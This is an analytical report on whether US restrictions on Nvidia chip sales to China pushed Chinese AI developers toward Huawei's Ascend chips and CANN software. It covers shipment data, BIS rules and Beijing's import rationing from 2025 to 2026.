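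The cost of retraining staff is harder to estimate. Huawei's Eric Xu admitted in September 2025 that CANN has a steep learning curve (Zhang and Jia, 2025, *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*). Huawei has worked with China's education ministry since 2020 to put Ascend into university courses, so new graduates may need less retraining than existing staff.

A firm that uses both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips must also write, test and update two versions of each important kernel. DeepSeek does this extra work. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, each component it released for Ascend in September 2026 matches one it had already released for Nvidia. Smaller firms may prefer to avoid the extra work, and Zhang and Jia note that other Chinese chipmakers (Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun) sell chips compatible with CUDA. A developer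 who lost access to the H20 could switch to one of these without helping to improve Huawei's CANN.

### "Built by use"

Xu responded to CANN's weaknesses by calling for more people to use it. "Software ecosystems are built by use," he said in the same month, and he expected engineers to switch eventually if they couldn't get Nvidia chips. Huawei opened CANN's source code, which made it easier for those users to fix and extend it. It promised to release all of CANN's kernels that September and other core parts, including Ascend C, in December. It also promised developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year, equal to about 1,900 910Cs at 16-bit precision.

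Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and export controls, suggested in August 2025 that as few as 200,000 Ascend chips might be enough for Huawei to start an ecosystem, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025). He accepted that an H20 ban would push more developers towards Huawei and might improve its software sooner.

But if 200,000 chips are enough, Huawei didn't need a ban to get there. It shipped about four times as many in 2025, mostly from parts it had acquired before the ban. Meituan's cluster equals only 6 per cent of those shipments. The ban could have sped up CANN's progress only by bringing in demanding customers who would otherwise have stayed away. Meituan and iFlytek weren't such customers, because they started work two years before Washington stopped H20 sales. DeepSeek might be one. It released its Ascend tools 17 months after the ban began,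 but it was also under pressure from Beijing and couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips in China, so it is unclear how much the H20 ban influenced its decision.

### Is CUDA losing its hold anyway?

Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told reporters in September 2026 that CUDA matters far less to leading laboratories than it did, according to the transcript from 凤凰网. He said Ascend had faced a huge software barrier two years earlier because academic researchers had grown up with PyTorch and CUDA. Models had since become more intricate, he said, and PyTorch's standard operations could no longer run them efficiently, so leading laboratories now write large custom kernels in newer languages. He dated the change to the previous 18 months, a period that began shortly before the H20 ban. He did not mention the H20 when explaining Ascend's progress, and the causes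 he gave would have applied with or without the ban.

Liao has an obvious interest in saying that the gap has almost closed. A laboratory with more custom kernels also has more to rewrite when it changes chips, so his argument works only if the new languages make that rewriting easier.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that alternative programming languages can make it easier to leave CUDA. It wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, an open-source language that it says offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports. DeepSeek first showed that TileLang worked on Nvidia chips. By September 2026, it also had a fast Ascend version of every TileLang kernel it used in training. But it needed help from Huawei's engineers, and most firms can't expect as much of their time.

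AI can also do some of the rewriting. Wen and colleagues cite a test in which leading AI models, asked directly for Ascend C kernels, got fewer than 5 per cent right. In their own system, the AI first writes the kernel in a simpler language, guided by expert examples, and then translates it in stages. This raised the share of correct kernels to 90.4 per cent, and 46.2 per cent ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard version. Gao and colleagues report that a system called EvoKernel raised correctness from 11 to 83 per cent on a different set of tasks.

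Making kernels run fast remains the harder part. For two newly invented operations, Wen and colleagues' system wrote kernels that ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch's versions, but a programmer working with AI then more than doubled those speeds. *AscendGYM*, published in November 2026, tested whether AI agents could speed up 17 existing Ascend kernels. About 70 per cent of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speedup of less than 1.2 times. Some of those kernels may already have been close to the chip's limit, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI would port a CUDA kernel. These tests also don't cover the faults that appear only when thousands of chips train together.

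American companies have left CUDA too. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* points out that Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, and that Anthropic has moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. It argues that if they could do this without government pressure, Chinese laboratories probably can as well. The comparison is useful but generous to Huawei, which, unlike Google and Amazon, cannot have its chips made at TSMC. AMD, by contrast, has less than 5 per cent of the market even though its chips match Nvidia's on paper, which Heim attributes to software. A few rich laboratories can therefore leave CUDA while most developers stay.

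### What China's leading laboratories train on

By July 2026, Chinese chips had more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

The best technical evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which TechCrunch reported in November 2026. Before training starts, a chip fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of this pattern survive in the finished model. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards match Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H20's. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun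 match the older Hopper generation. LongCat-2.0 has no Nvidia trace, which supports Meituan's account.

The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, and a laboratory could have done the training on another. It also can't show where the chips were. Сизов (2026) notes in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story, that they may have been in data centres outside China.

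DeepSeek released V4 a year after the H20 ban began, and it apparently started training the model on a better Nvidia chip than the H20. So losing the H20 had not moved DeepSeek's most important training to Huawei's chips.

This doesn't prove that CUDA kept DeepSeek with Nvidia. Blackwell is also a much faster chip, so a laboratory with no attachment to CUDA would still choose it if it could get it. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells over two to three months. Meituan used roughly ten times as much chip time for a model of similar size, running its 50,000 chips for just over a month.

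Xu expects the balance to change in 2027. He said that tests of training on the 950DT had gone well, and that many Chinese models would be trained on it from then on. Even if he is right, the laboratories training them may not stay with Huawei, because tools that make it easier to leave Nvidia also make it easier to return. The code DeepSeek released in December 2026 runs on Blackwell as well as Ascend, and TileLang also works on both.

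## What happened when Nvidia's chips were withheld, allowed and refused?

From April 2025, Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to China, restarted them and then offered a better chip, while Beijing turned away many of the chips. Each change roughly tests whether American denial drives buyers to Huawei. If it does, orders should move to Huawei when Washington withholds Nvidia's chips and back to Nvidia when it allows them.

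| Period | Washington | Beijing | What reached buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Withheld the H20 | Left its own limits unenforced | No newly licensed H20s |
| July–December 2025 | Promised H20 licences | Pressed firms not to buy | Very few H20s |
| December 2025–July 2026 | Approved the H200, with ten buyers cleared by May | Held back import permission | No known licensed H200s |
| August–November 2026 | Kept H200 licences in place | Admitted small batches | About 10,000 H200s each for several firms |

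### Three months without the H20

Washington alone kept the H20 out of China only between April and July 2025, so those months are the best test of the claim. They provide little evidence, though, because Huawei couldn't have made many extra Ascends so quickly. Chinese firms had also just bought a great many Nvidia chips, and those with new H20s had no urgent need for Ascends. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2025, even though H20 sales stopped in April.

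The halt probably did more to change buyers' expectations. Emerging Technology Observatory notes that it came without warning and left firms that had built their systems around the H20 vulnerable. A firm that expects another halt has a reason to try Ascend even after sales resume.

### Washington's warning about Ascend

On 13 May 2025, during the halt, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on an existing rule that forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item covered by US export law if they know someone has broken that law in connection with it.

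BIS reasons that Huawei probably designs Ascend chips with American software, or has them made on machines based on American technology, so US law covers the chips even if they never leave Asia. Huawei would then have needed a US licence to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the chips. BIS presumes that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D involved a violation unless a company can confirm that the licences existed. The warning lists these three as examples but covers any Chinese-designed chip above BIS's performance limits, so it almost certainly covers the Ascend 950 too.

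"Knowledge" in this rule includes awareness that a violation is highly likely, so a company that has read the warning can't claim it didn't know. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025) traces this use of warnings to 2022, when BIS listed aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US controls, which put anyone who serviced them on notice. He also reports that BIS officials read the new guidance broadly and have told industry groups that a firm could be liable for supplying a part for a server that contains an Ascend, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce official, finds the legal basis unclear, since such a firm arguably isn't using or servicing the chip itself.

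The guidance exposes both Chinese and foreign users to fines and the loss of export privileges, and exempts only those who obtain a chip to test it. But these penalties are a greater threat to companies that do business with the United States. There is little sign that the guidance reduced use inside China, where Huawei sold nearly everything it could make in 2025 and Meituan and DeepSeek have openly described their work on Chinese chips.

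A data-centre owner in another country has more reason to worry, but Huawei had few chips to sell abroad anyway. In September 2026 a journalist asked Huawei's Eric Xu about reports that Malaysia might build its national AI programme around the 910C. Xu replied that Huawei supplied only a very limited group of foreign customers, who either couldn't get another system or wanted an alternative, according to the transcript from 凤凰网. BIS does not appear to have amended the guidance or announced any penalty under it by December 2026.

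### Washington relents, Beijing refuses

In July 2025 Washington promised to license the H20 again. Chinese firms still bought very few, which suggests that American denial had not been the main obstacle. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in late October.

Chinese officials had intervened almost at once. That July the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August officials pressed firms not to order the chip, and the *Financial Times* linked this pressure to Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". In September the paper reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

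The September order suggests that Beijing objected to more than the H20. If Lutnick's remark provoked the August pressure, some of China's turn away from Nvidia was a response to how US officials defended selling the H20, not to their earlier decision to withhold it.

### The H200 and the CloudMatrix argument

President Trump approved sales of the H200 on 8 December 2025, on condition that the US government receive 25 per cent of the revenue. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had found that CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which contains 72 of the newer Blackwell chips. The decision also reflected estimates that Huawei's production capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

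John Moolenaar answered four days later in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that CloudMatrix did outperform the NVL72, but only by using more than five times as many chips. He argued that the measure that mattered was a country's total computing power, in which China remained far behind. He also doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all, without foreign parts.

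Moolenaar was closer than the White House on the number of 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 430,000 in 2026, far fewer than the White House's few million. But he underrated Huawei's ability to work around its shortages, since Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascends of all types that year. The White House's premise is also somewhat at odds with its policy of selling the H200. If Huawei could make a few million 910Cs, Chinese firms would need the H200 much less, and selling it would keep them as Nvidia customers mainly because of CUDA.

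### The Chinese debate

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to accept the offer of H200 chips. Those in favour argued that China had enough engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, so refusing the H200 would slow the training of new models. The *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that chips such as the H100 and H200 still had an advantage in training.

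Opponents feared a new dependence that Washington could exploit at any time. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening couldn't repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused. Others worried that imports would deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers just when they needed large orders and feedback from users. An interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had warned in July 2025 that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers.

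These opponents largely share Lutnick's theory that buying American chips strengthens CUDA and slows the development of China's own chips, which is why they want China to buy fewer. Selling chips can restrain Huawei as Lutnick hoped only if Beijing lets firms buy them.

Beijing rationed the H200. In early 2026 it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Emerging Technology Observatory, and considered making buyers take some Chinese chips with each order. The firms didn't order the chips immediately, partly because of Washington. Its January rules required an outside laboratory to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. In February the State Department slowed the process further by pushing for tighter terms.

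By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, which left Beijing as the main obstacle. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials would allow firms limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000, and wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

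This policy favoured Huawei for inference, where its Ascend chips are easiest to use, and allowed Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese labs still depend on them most.

The firms wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters had also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that meets US limits. That is twice the number of Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some of the cards may not arrive, but the orders show that firms short of H200s did not simply turn to Huawei.

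### Who replaced Nvidia?

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000.

Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent to 678,000, which implies about 1.21 million a year earlier and a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose by at most about 270,000. Even if every additional Ascend had replaced an Nvidia chip, Huawei would have made up only about half of the drop.

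IDC's totals for 2025, about 2.2 million for Nvidia and 812,000 for Huawei, allow a rough estimate for the months in between.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
| Huawei | Just over 0.3 million | About 0.5 million | 0.57 million |

If IDC counted the same products each time, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 310,000 between the last two periods, while Huawei's rose by only about 60,000. This is consistent with Huawei lacking chips rather than customers.

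Some buyers chose other Chinese makers, and those orders did not help Huawei. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19 per cent of the market, or about 380,000 chips. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that IDC did not list the Nvidia products it counted or say whether they included the B200 and B300, Blackwell chips that Washington bars from China. Licensed H200s can't account for the 678,000, because the first ones arrived in August. Probably few were H20s, since Nvidia sold so little of that chip in late 2025. The rest may be weaker cards that meet US limits, smuggled chips or both. If smuggled chips make up a large part of the total, the figures are weaker evidence about official policy than they seem.

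Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei's own data showed Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead by about 106,000 chips at the end of June. Xu could still be right if Huawei passed Nvidia over the summer, or if he left out smuggled chips or measured something other than units.

Bernstein's forecast of about 8 per cent for Nvidia implies an even larger shift. Its analysts expected Huawei's share to reach about 50 per cent in 2026, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The wide gap between Bernstein's and IDC's figures suggests that the two firms count different things.

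### Was it Washington or Beijing?

None of these figures isolates the effect of American denial. Stockpiled, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips would hide part of the shift to Huawei that a complete and lasting ban might cause. Other influences make the effect of denial look larger than it is. State bodies were buying Chinese chips from official procurement lists, and demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply, so Huawei's sales would have grown in 2026 even if Washington had never restricted the H20.

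American controls may have started the turn to Huawei. Washington began cutting Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019 and extended the limits to all of China in 2022. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that they forced it to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but Xu gave a similar account. Xu said that the Chinese people would not accept others deciding whether they could buy certain products, and that even a less advanced chip was worth having if its supply was secure.

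The other reading is that Beijing would have forced the change anyway. Huawei's programme was well under way before the H20 ban, and Chinese regulators were already discouraging firms from buying the chip, as Bloomberg reported in September 2024. The *Financial Times* reported similar pressure in March 2025. Beijing kept restricting Nvidia after Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The fear that imports will take customers from Chinese chipmakers would apply to any good foreign chip, however reliable its supply.

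The first reading better explains why Beijing wanted independence, and the second better explains why American licences did not restore Nvidia's sales. But the controls that Xu and Huang complain about go back years, and the H20 halt added little to them. The halt may have hardened Beijing's attitude in 2025. If so, it did damage to Nvidia's position that the July reversal couldn't repair, though that damage is hard to separate from the effects of Lutnick's remark and Huawei's improving chips.

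### Chips in Hong Kong

By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters. Beijing had let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each but had not approved bulk imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any of these chips that Nvidia had shipped legally had already cleared Washington's controls, and only Beijing was keeping them out of mainland data centres.

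Washington then moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing. On 16 November BIS filed a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

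The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

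The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year, according to Technopolis News. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia may have stopped because of Beijing's restrictions or out of caution. Its sales to China were under heavier scrutiny after Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, resigned the week before. Harvey Jones, the new chair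 of Nvidia's board, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, H200 servers cost about 250,000 yuan ($37,000) per chip in China. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 that Reuters' sources said were stockpiled in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold many of the Hong Kong chips in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. If the stockpile is close to that size, then even if Nvidia ships no more H200s, Beijing could give Chinese firms several times as many as Nvidia sold them in that quarter.
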